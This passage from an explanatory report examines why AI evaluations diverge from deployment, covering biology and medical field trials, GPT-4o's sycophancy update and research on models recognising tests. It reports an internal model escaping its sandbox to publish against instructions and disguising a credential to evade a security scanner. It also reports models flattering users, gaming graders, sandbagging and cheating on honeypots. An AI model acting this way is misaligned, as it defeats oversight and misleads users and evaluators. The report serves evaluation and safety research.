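Other measures lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate and final steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose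 this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

In planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. Those forecasts were far too high for both groups, but the ratio they imply, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but it is unclear whether they overestimated how much the models would help.

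The benchmarks left out both physical work and beginners. Experts who know the technical terms write the questions, while a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Of the participants with language models, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less useful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

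The models also frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents when participants asked for help assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues had picked these models partly for their scores on benchmarks that included cloning scenarios, so a high score didn't guarantee good advice, even on questions a computer could check.

The trial differed from real use in several ways. The researchers used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, which made them more helpful than the ordinary products. They also supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and forbade homework. The models are now old, since the trial began with releases such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The researchers added GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, when little time remained to use them. Hong and colleagues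 warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

In both trials, a model's own score was a poor guide to what people achieved with it. A hospital that trusts the medical score may launch a product that doesn't help patients. That is usually a more harmful mistake than adding safeguards against a danger that is smaller than it looks, which a developer may do if it trusts the biology score.

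### A model that works for hours or days

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

In one incident, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to report the results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour finding a weakness and then published its entry. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

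In another incident, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's safeguards mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result.

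A short test can make a persistent model look almost as safe as one that gives up. Suppose a model that keeps trying has a 1% chance per minute of finding a way around a barrier. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one success in $t$ minutes is $1-(1-0.01)^t$, which is about 10% in a ten-minute test and about 45% in an hour. The extra time makes no difference for a model that gives up after the first refusal, so a longer task raises the risk more when the model is persistent.

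The contest incident happened during an internal evaluation, so it does not fit a simple contrast between the laboratory and production. OpenAI was measuring the model's research skill when it came across the safety failure. Evidently the company already had tasks long enough to reveal the problem, but its safety tests did not cover it. Checking the transcripts of long capability tests for safety failures seems an easy improvement.

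OpenAI used the failures to build new evaluations, a practice it calls incident-derived evaluation. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company reports that improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. Such a link between test results and outcomes would validate the method empirically, but OpenAI gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how strong the link is.

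Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replays were inexact, because the model does not act the same way every time and OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the environments. Good behavior in a replay might therefore be luck. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

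A critique in the newsletter thezvi credits OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details, but argues that the central problem remains, because the model still puts its goal above its instructions and the company just catches it more often. It also says that OpenAI doesn't explain how the new system would catch behaviour that nobody anticipated. That seems right about the evaluations, because a test made from past incidents is good at detecting repeats, but a more capable model may find a different way around the same restriction. The training on remembering instructions does address a cause, though probably only one of several.

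### An update that users liked

The last case is the hardest to blame on an artificial setting. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

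OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what each test showed. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored tasks, generally looked good, including those of behaviour. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In A/B tests, which give a small share of real users the new version and compare the results with those for the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the good results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

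The A/B test was highly realistic, with real people using the real product for their own purposes, but it had weak construct validity. OpenAI judged the versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which can favour a model that flatters people. The update had also added users' thumbs ratings to the model's training reward signals, so OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then used approval as evidence that the training had gone well.

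A health care trial described by Raman and colleagues illustrates the same weakness. Health workers liked the notes they had written with a language model's help, but on-site laboratory tests showed that the model had not improved their ability to give tests to the patients who needed them.

Laboratory tests also missed the effects of time and scale. In its first statement, quoted in a community forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how users' interactions evolve. One flattering reply is pleasant, and a person may need weeks to notice that the model never disagrees. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. At that scale, a harm that affects one user in a million each week reaches 500 people, but a trial group of 10,000 would probably include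 no one affected. The flattery in this update was far from rare, though, so scale probably mattered mostly because many more people could notice it and complain.

Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. OpenAI largely agrees, and has promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good. That promise will be hard to apply, because the testers had not flagged sycophancy as such, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. A company that stopped every launch that felt slightly off to someone might never launch anything, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

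### The case for laboratory tests

Field trials are still not a practical replacement for laboratory tests. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, about 22,600 hours in total. The researchers paid them by the hour, trained them in safety and kept a biosafety laboratory running, yet the main measure depended on only nine successes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should describe how people's behaviour changes instead of running formal hypothesis tests. Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports this, because its record of intermediate steps was more informative than its main result. But a developer still needs an estimate with an interval to judge whether the added risk is below some limit.

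Field trials also take time, and companies replace models quickly. The biology results appeared six months after the last session, and GPT-4o was almost two years old when *Nature Medicine* published the medical trial. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA that the company had phased out the tested model and, citing internal data, said its current models were significantly better at health questions. A retailer deciding this month whether to switch models can't wait for a field trial.

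Laboratory tests are faster than field trials. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) studied how medical conversations begin in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. They generated all 24 of their scripted conversations on one day in July and released the results in August. They tested three recent models on four cases, each opening with a vague message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, this happened in 0 of 12. A field trial would have needed a new group of people to test that change.

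The study is a small demonstration, with one run per case and no real patients. One of the three model names also refers to whichever version OpenAI currently serves, so even a laboratory test isn't always repeatable. But the study weakens the objection that the Oxford findings are out of date, because the newer models still often gave advice before asking questions. Further support comes from an evaluation cited by Hua and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that belonged in an emergency department. New models don't change how people describe an illness, so findings about users may stay relevant longer than findings about a particular model. The size of the gap could still have changed a great deal since 2024.

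Raman and colleagues argue that coding evaluations are representative of deployment because testers can reproduce the work inside a sandbox, while health care depends on human behaviour that benchmarks can't fully capture. The case of OpenAI's long-running model suggests that coding evaluations are less representative than they claim. A sandbox can reproduce the tools and files, but testers still learn little about a model that works all night from an evaluation that ends after a few minutes or counts only correct answers.

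Their more practical proposal is to test in stages. A developer starts with a benchmark, collects a small sample of real conversations to check the task assumptions, and pays for a behavioural study or a randomised trial only where an outcome assumption is both important and uncertain. This would keep field trials rare enough to afford. But somebody has to decide in advance which assumptions matter, and they can miss one. OpenAI, for example, had not thought to test for sycophancy before a launch.

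### Which gaps a better laboratory test could have closed

The sycophancy gap was the easiest to close. A tester could write a few hundred messages in which people describe foolish plans or unjustified anger, send them to the old and new models, and have graders count how often each model simply agrees. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Some of these tests should include stored memories of earlier chats, since the company found that memory sometimes made the effect worse. Harm that builds up over months would still be hard to detect with such tests.

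A better laboratory test could also have found much of what earlier tests missed in the long-running model. It would have needed tasks lasting hours, working tools, barriers to the goal, and a grader that judged the whole run, none of which requires public users. Such a test could probably have revealed that the model kept trying to get around restrictions, even if it missed the particular methods the model later used. The result would be less certain if the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour in response.

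Raman and colleagues' figures suggest that a better benchmark could close about half of the medical trial's gap in naming conditions (31 of 61 points). It would have to use patients' own words and several turns of conversation. Testers would need to collect those words from real people only once, and could then reuse them with later models.

Better simulated patients might reduce the need for new recordings. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a test of medical chatbots that uses more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages, based on how real patients communicate. The test exposed a failure, termed de-escalation risk, in both a medically trained model and general-purpose ones. (In triage, escalating means sending a patient to more urgent care.) Hua and colleagues had their simulated patient answer only the questions the model asked, so that it could not recite every symptom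 at the start.

Testers would still have to check the simulator against people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes giving simulated and real users the same tasks and comparing their conversations on eight dimensions. The comparison can show that simulated users are too alike as a group, even if each conversation looks natural. The simulators in that study still missed some behaviour specific to particular subjects. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated shoppers matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well, so a test that relies on them may be least accurate for people the AI system already serves badly.

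The other half of the medical gap depends on what patients notice, remember and decide to do, so measuring it requires human participants. A developer could shrink this half of the gap by changing the product, for instance by ending each conversation with one clear recommendation, but would then have to check that patients follow it.

The biology gap is the hardest to close with a laboratory test of the model. Testers could have used beginners' questions instead of experts' and had a computer check the DNA sequences and reagents that the models recommended. This would have exposed some of the bad advice, but not shown whether a beginner can keep cells alive and free of contamination for weeks, or how much a model helps. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials to measure those things more precisely, but these would delay the results further.

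## Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

If evaluation awareness changes how the assistant behaves, the retailer's tests will not show how it behaves with customers.

Recognising a test changed how often OpenAI's o3 model misbehaved, according to OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, built scenarios to catch covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. o3 occasionally wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic has since warned that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

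### Three measurements of recognition

The simplest way to measure test recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model that can may not do so in the middle of a task.

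Researchers can also check whether a model recognises a test without being asked. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A second model reads this text and flags any run with verbalised awareness, where the first model wrote that it was in a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* likewise treats a model's ability to tell tests from deployment and its tendency to do so as separate questions.

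Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story, such as how a grader will score the answer or whether a monitor will see an action. The retailer's assistant would be metagaming if it refused a refund because an auditor might read the log, even if it never considered whether the customer was real. This reasoning can also be wrong, as when a model correctly identifies an alignment test but concludes that the test rewards obedience to every instruction.

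*SCARCE* (2026), a study of groups of coding agents, has examples of both kinds of reasoning. One agent had to bid for working time when its deadline was zero seconds away. It reasoned that the scenario might be testing whether it would invent a workable bid, and decided to honestly declare zero. In another run, an agent wrote "Let me think about what the grader expects here". This is metagaming even if the agent had not concluded that it was in a test.

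Williams and colleagues applied all three measurements to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, comparing production conversations, replayed conversations and six groups of traditional tests. The scheming tests include the scenarios from the work with Apollo, and the reward-hacking tests tempt a model to earn a good score without doing the task properly.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
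|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

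As a classifier, GPT-5.2 could identify almost every traditional test, public or private. Its reasoning mostly referred to obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations it misclassified as tests came from people informally trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments, so some of these mistakes are understandable.

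The classifier had an advantage over an agent partway through a task, because it received the complete transcript in a fresh session and was asked whether it came from a test. The 99% figures therefore suggest that the tests contain plenty of clues, but they do not show that GPT-5.2 noticed those clues in 99% of runs.

The zeros in the third column also need to be read carefully, because that monitor checked only for awareness of an alignment test. Williams and colleagues therefore expected it to find nothing in mathematics or coding benchmarks. On the scheming tests, where the monitor did apply, GPT-5.2 mentioned the test in about a quarter of runs, although a classifier could identify nearly all the runs as tests.

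Replayed conversations come much closer to production on all three measurements. The largest relative difference is in verbalised awareness, 0.007% against 0.018%, but those rates are only about 21 and 54 runs out of roughly 300,000 each. This is good evidence that replay removes most of the clues that an ordinary chat is a test. The evidence is weaker for agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that more capable models get better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and made-up data.

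Verbalised awareness can also fall for reasons unrelated to realism. Williams and colleagues, using a slightly different definition, counted 10.3 mentions of a test per 100,000 production replies from GPT-5.2 and 2.2 from GPT-5.4. The newer model may have suspected a test less often or just mentioned its suspicions less often.

### Why recognition alone does not show a change in behaviour

Suppose a model treats a share $a_T$ of test runs and a share $a_P$ of production runs as tests. It fails at rate $f_1$ in the runs that it treats as tests and at rate $f_0$ in the others. If the tasks are otherwise identical, the gap between the measured failure rate and the real one is

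$$F_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{production}} = (a_T - a_P)(f_1 - f_0).$$

The measurements above provide estimates, with varying reliability, of the first bracket. They provide no information about the second.

Suppose the retailer's assistant treats 99% of test conversations and 5% of real ones as tests. If it breaks the refund rules 2% of the time whether or not it treats a conversation as a test, the gap is zero, and the retailer can trust the score despite the high rate of recognition. If it breaks them in 1% of the conversations it treats as tests and 6% of the others, the failure rate will be about 1% in testing and nearly 6% with real customers. If the 1% and 6% were swapped, the test would overstate the real failure rate by the same amount.

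Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a case in which a model reasoned more about tests but hardly changed its behaviour. During a stretch of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. One of the tests is a survey whose answers will supposedly decide what powers the model gets in a later deployment. The model submits its answers privately and then must give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it the added powers if the answers look too power-seeking. As training went on, o3 reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change.

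The later stages of training are harder to interpret. Between the end of that stretch and the released model, metagaming in a test about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI may have taught the model to behave well for good reasons, or it may have taught the model to stop writing down its reasoning about graders while still relying on it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which. In another test that gives the model a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

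That second test also shows that verbalised awareness depends on more than how artificial a scenario looks. In both versions, the prompt states that this is an evaluation. In one version a high score blocks the model's deployment, and in the other a low score does. Mentions of the evaluation rose during training only in the first version, where the model had something to gain by doing badly. The difference between the two rates doesn't measure realism, because the scenarios are equally artificial.

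Williams and colleagues had monitors read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and score how much any awareness of being tested influenced its decisions. The monitors found influence more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But a monitor can only judge what the model writes in its reasoning, which can be a poor guide to how it acts. In *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, a game in which an agent can pay to avoid killing animals, one model wrote that it would treat the simulated livestock with respect "as a moral agent would" but killed 38.7% of the animals.

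### Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that do not

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, compares runs in which the model's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. Among runs with dangerous tasks and readable reasoning, signs of suspicion appeared in 19% of single-turn runs and 6% of closed-loop runs, where the model sees the result of each action before choosing the next. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the runs with signs of suspicion. It acted unsafely in 24% of its runs with these signs and 39% of its runs without them. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they showed signs of suspicion.

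A second classifier, from a different family of models, gave similar rates of suspicion, so the labels are probably sound. The claim that suspicion changes behaviour is much weaker, because an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and make the model more cautious. Suspicion and caution would then occur together even if suspicion had no effect.

In a hypothetical example, a model completes 1,000 runs with a blatant hazard and 1,000 with a subtle one. It acts unsafely in 15% of the blatant runs and 51% of the subtle ones, and within each type the rate is the same whether or not it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 60% of the blatant runs and 20% of the subtle ones. When all the runs are combined, the model acts unsafely in 24% of those where it suspects a test and 39% of those where it doesn't, only because it suspects a test more often when the hazard is blatant.

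| | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion, blatant hazard | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| Suspicion, subtle hazard | 200 | 102 | 51% |
| All runs with suspicion | 800 | 192 | 24% |
| No suspicion, blatant hazard | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| No suspicion, subtle hazard | 800 | 408 | 51% |
| All runs without suspicion | 1,200 | 468 | 39% |

The totals match DeepSeek's 24% and 39% exactly, although suspicion has no effect in this example. The real explanation may well be different, and *SayDo* warns that simulated tests could underestimate unsafe actions in deployment if the pattern holds more generally. It also reports that awareness does not seem to influence outcomes systematically. In one run, the model's reasoning identified the environment as a simulated evaluation and raised the possibility that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then concluded that "the eval probably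 wants the pour done", and the model went ahead with the pour.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing what the model knows while keeping the task the same. *HarvestBench* simply adds a statement to the prompt. Normally, nothing in the game indicates that anyone is counting dead animals.

| Model | Share of animals killed, purpose hidden | Prompt says that this is an evaluation | Prompt says that animal deaths are scored |
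|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 10% | Below 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not compared here | No significant change | Below 1% |

The bare statement roughly halved deaths with Sonnet 5 (p = 0.009) and had no detectable effect on Haiku 4.5 (p = 0.34). Naming what was scored had a very large effect on both models.

Newer models may respond more strongly to simply being told that they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models in a honeypot, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Some runs included a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rates were 34% and 7%.

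Fable 5.2 also cheated least on a wider set of honeypots, in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable scoring rule, it cheated. If that result is typical, a benchmark of honeypots would make Fable 5.2 look about three times as honest as a model that behaves much the same in ordinary work. Whether it is typical is very uncertain, since peralice calls the findings very tentative, did the research in a couple of days, and chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments.

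Experiments of this kind have a weakness that makes their null results hard to read. Telling a model that it is in a test can only affect the runs in which it had not already worked this out. In the notation above, the statement changes the failure rate by

$$F_{\text{told}} - F_{\text{test}} = (1 - a_T)(f_1 - f_0).$$

If the model already treats 80% of the runs as tests, the experiment will show only a fifth of the full effect. A true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 2, which a small study would probably not detect. Haiku 4.5 may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised the game as a test from the start.

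A positive result is ambiguous too, because telling the model that its behaviour is being measured may also remind it that behaviour matters. This is a bigger problem with the statement that animal deaths count towards the score, which comes close to an instruction to avoid them.

### Suppressing the model's internal signal

Anthropic has studied this question by trying to make models less aware that they are being tested. It ran these experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models, and reported them in its system cards, which describe how it tested each model.

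The method relies on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. Researchers collect activations from two sets of texts that differ mainly in whether they suggest a test. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction $v$ associated with being in a test:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{testing}} - \bar{h}_{\text{conversation}}.$$

While the model works through a scenario, researchers replace each activation $h$ at a chosen layer with $h - \alpha v$, where $v$ represents the model's recognition of a test and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The prompt stays the same, so it gives the model no extra hint. Telling a model that it is being tested may change little if it already recognises the test, and subtracting $v$ avoids this problem. If the model treats 80% of runs as tests and the intervention removes that recognition completely, the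 experiment will show four-fifths of the effect of recognition on behaviour.

Changing a model's activations can damage it in ways unrelated to test awareness. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random directions as a control. If these cause just as much misbehaviour, the direction associated with test awareness has no special role.

Anthropic reports evidence that recognising a test changes the behaviour of what appears to be Claude Opus 4.6. According to a system-card passage quoted in a discussion under *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing an internal direction that contrasts testing with conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced verbalised awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often than the ordinary versions of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Random directions and the others Anthropic tried had much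 smaller effects on both measures.

Recognising the test evidently made the model look better than it otherwise would have, by enough to change its rank among earlier models. It did not, however, hide behaviour worse than that of every model Anthropic had already released. A developer who only wanted to know whether the new model was safer than Sonnet 4.5 would have got the right answer with or without the intervention.

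The evidence is less conclusive than it looks, for two reasons. First, only one of several directions had a clear effect, and the best of several will tend to look stronger than it is. Second, a direction that separates tests from conversations may also carry other information. Tests contain more suspicious requests than conversations do, so removing the direction might make a model less wary of bad requests in general. The model would then misbehave more even if it still recognised the test. Removing random directions cannot rule this out, since they are unlikely to affect wariness. A better control would be to remove a direction for suspicion built only from real conversations.

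The method gave less consistent results when researchers used similar contrasts to steer o3, which became more aligned on some tests and less aligned on others. This would be surprising if recognising a test always made models behave better.

### Six models that did worse in the test than in production

Unlike these experiments, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares a test with production itself, for six of OpenAI's models. It covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Hsu and Arnesen compared the models' success in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their success in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

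All six models succeeded less often in the test than in production, contrary to the usual fear that a model will behave better in a test. According to Infobae, the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

Even the lowest of those production rates is far above the 0.018% that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues sampled ordinary ChatGPT traffic, while Hsu and Arnesen picked out moments when a coding agent ran into something safety-related, and the monitors probably differed too. Rates of awareness from different studies are comparable only if the tasks and definitions match. Some real users were working with an agent that had described their work as a test.

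Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation is what the model believed the test was about. The success rate was 46.1% across all attempts, 61.3% when the model's reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it mistook the aim for resisting prompt injection. (In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page, hoping an agent will follow them.) The models that most often named the wrong aim had the largest gaps.

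An agent may respond differently to the same warning if it expects a test. Suppose a retailer's assistant opens an order and finds a note saying "Do not refund: payment under dispute". The note might be a genuine warning from a colleague, which the assistant should obey, or it might have been planted by a thief. An assistant that expects a test of prompt injection will tend to ignore the note and issue the refund, which a test of respect for warnings will mark as a failure. In production, where it expects no trick, the same assistant may follow the note.

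The difference between 61.3% and 22.8% is correlational, so it has the same weakness as the comparison in *SayDo*. Perhaps some warnings were badly written, looked more like attacks and were harder to interpret correctly. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also ran an intervention. Stating only that the agent was in an evaluation produced no significant change. Success substantially increased when they stated the evaluation's correct aim and substantially decreased when they stated an incorrect one.

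The first of those results is weaker than it sounds because most runs already mentioned a test, so the statement could add little. Naming an aim has a clearer effect, but this could be partly because the agent treats the words as an instruction. An agent that reads "this tests whether you respect warnings" has in effect been told to respect them. Even so, the experiment shows that a belief about the aim is enough to change the score a lot.

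That belief may not account for the whole gap. Verbalised awareness can't have differed by more than 79.1 points between the test and production for any model (83.7 minus 4.6). By the formula above, recognition would have had to lower a model's success by at least 47 points to produce the largest gap, 37.4 points. That is more than the 38.5 points separating attempts with the right aim from those with the wrong one. Silent recognition could make up some of the shortfall, and a single model may respond more strongly than the average.

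The most obvious alternative explanation for the higher failure rate in tests is that the test situations only approximately matched the real ones, as the researchers acknowledge. A warning in a real codebase may be clearer than one in a test, or easier to obey. Safety tests also favour hard cases, which would raise the failure rate even if the model never suspected it was being tested. Six models from one company, on one kind of task, are also too narrow a sample to establish that safety tests are generally too harsh.

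The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports in its December post that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. But the gap between test and production scores differed by as much as 27.2 points between models. One model could score 27 points below another in the test and match it in production, so a retailer choosing between two models with similar test scores has little reason to rely on the difference.

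### Too kind or too harsh

The suppression experiments and the honeypots suggest that recognising a test makes a model look safer than it is, while Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it makes a model look less safe. Both can be true if a model's behaviour depends on what it infers the test is for. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, makes this argument but does not measure the effect. An agent that expects a performance test may put completing the task ahead of safety, while one that expects a safety test may refuse work it could have done safely.

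The measured failure rate is then a weighted sum, like prevalence, but the weights are the shares of test runs in which the model infers each aim or suspects nothing. Suppose the assistant breaks the refund rules in 1% of runs when it expects a safety test, 12% when it expects a customer satisfaction test, and 5% when it suspects nothing. Suppose also that it never suspects a test in production, so its failure rate there is 5%. The retailer writes two tests, and the assistant recognises each as a test in 90% of runs.

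| Test | Expects a safety test | Expects a satisfaction test | Suspects nothing | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who openly try to steal | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Customers who complain about slow refunds | 10% | 80% | 10% | 10.2% |

The measured failure rate is half the real rate in one test and double it in the other. The recognition rate is the same in both, so the retailer can't tell from it whether to adjust the score up or down.

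Capability tests can also score a model too low or too high. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as Kumari describes it, raises the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. The developer would then underestimate a dangerous ability. Recognising a test can also inflate a score. In one run in *SCARCE*, an agent working on a SWE-Bench task decided to look for the published fix for that issue instead of working one out. Success by that route would be little evidence of how it handles a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

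The retailer would benefit most from also recording what the assistant infers the test is for. A grader could note this for each run, and the retailer could group the runs by inferred aim and compare their failure rates. It could then rerun the test with the clues to that aim removed or altered. If the score barely changes, recognition probably matters little for that test. A large change would show the direction of the error, but the retailer would still need some production data to learn its size.

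## Can replayed conversations forecast a new model's behaviour?

Before it switches models, the retailer already has a lot of production data from its customers' conversations with the old assistant. It could replay these conversations with the candidate model in a deployment simulation and use the share of bad replies to forecast how often customers will get them after launch. Williams and colleagues made such forecasts for several OpenAI models and compared them with what happened in production, with mixed results. The stricter reading of NIST's "empirically validated" requires this kind of check.

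Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an earlier version in their December 2025 post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The June 2026 paper uses that post's list of misaligned behaviours, with small refinements.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has seven steps:

1. The testers pick user messages at random from recent traffic with the old model, after software has stripped out account identifiers and other identifying details.
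2. They keep the conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and throw away everything after it, including the old model's reply.
3. The candidate model reads the prefix and writes its own reply, running in software that imitates the live service.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. The testers add anything important to the list, write a grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and then freeze those instructions.
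6. The graders label the replies. The share they flag is the forecast, which the developer can publish and consider when deciding whether to release the model.
7. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies. The testers compare the two rates and look for misbehaviour that their list missed.

Write $X \to Y$ for the candidate model $X$ replying to prefixes from the old model $Y$. With $N$ prefixes $h_i$ and new replies $x_i$, the forecast for misbehaviour $c$ is

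$$r_c(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_c(h_i, x_i),$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if the grader flags the reply and 0 if it doesn't. Because the prefixes are a random sample, nobody has to estimate the weights in the prevalence formula. The forecast does assume that people will send the new model roughly what they sent the old one.

Using the same graders before and after release keeps the comparison fair but hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all harassing replies, it might flag 20 per 100,000 in both the simulation and production, and the forecast would look perfect even though users were getting 40. For misaligned behaviours, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, so a model that stopped writing down its intentions could look better in both measurements without behaving any better.

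### The trial on the GPT-5 models

The trial used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, employees, coding agents, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. The retailer's assistant would probably run through the API, so the results don't directly cover a service like it.

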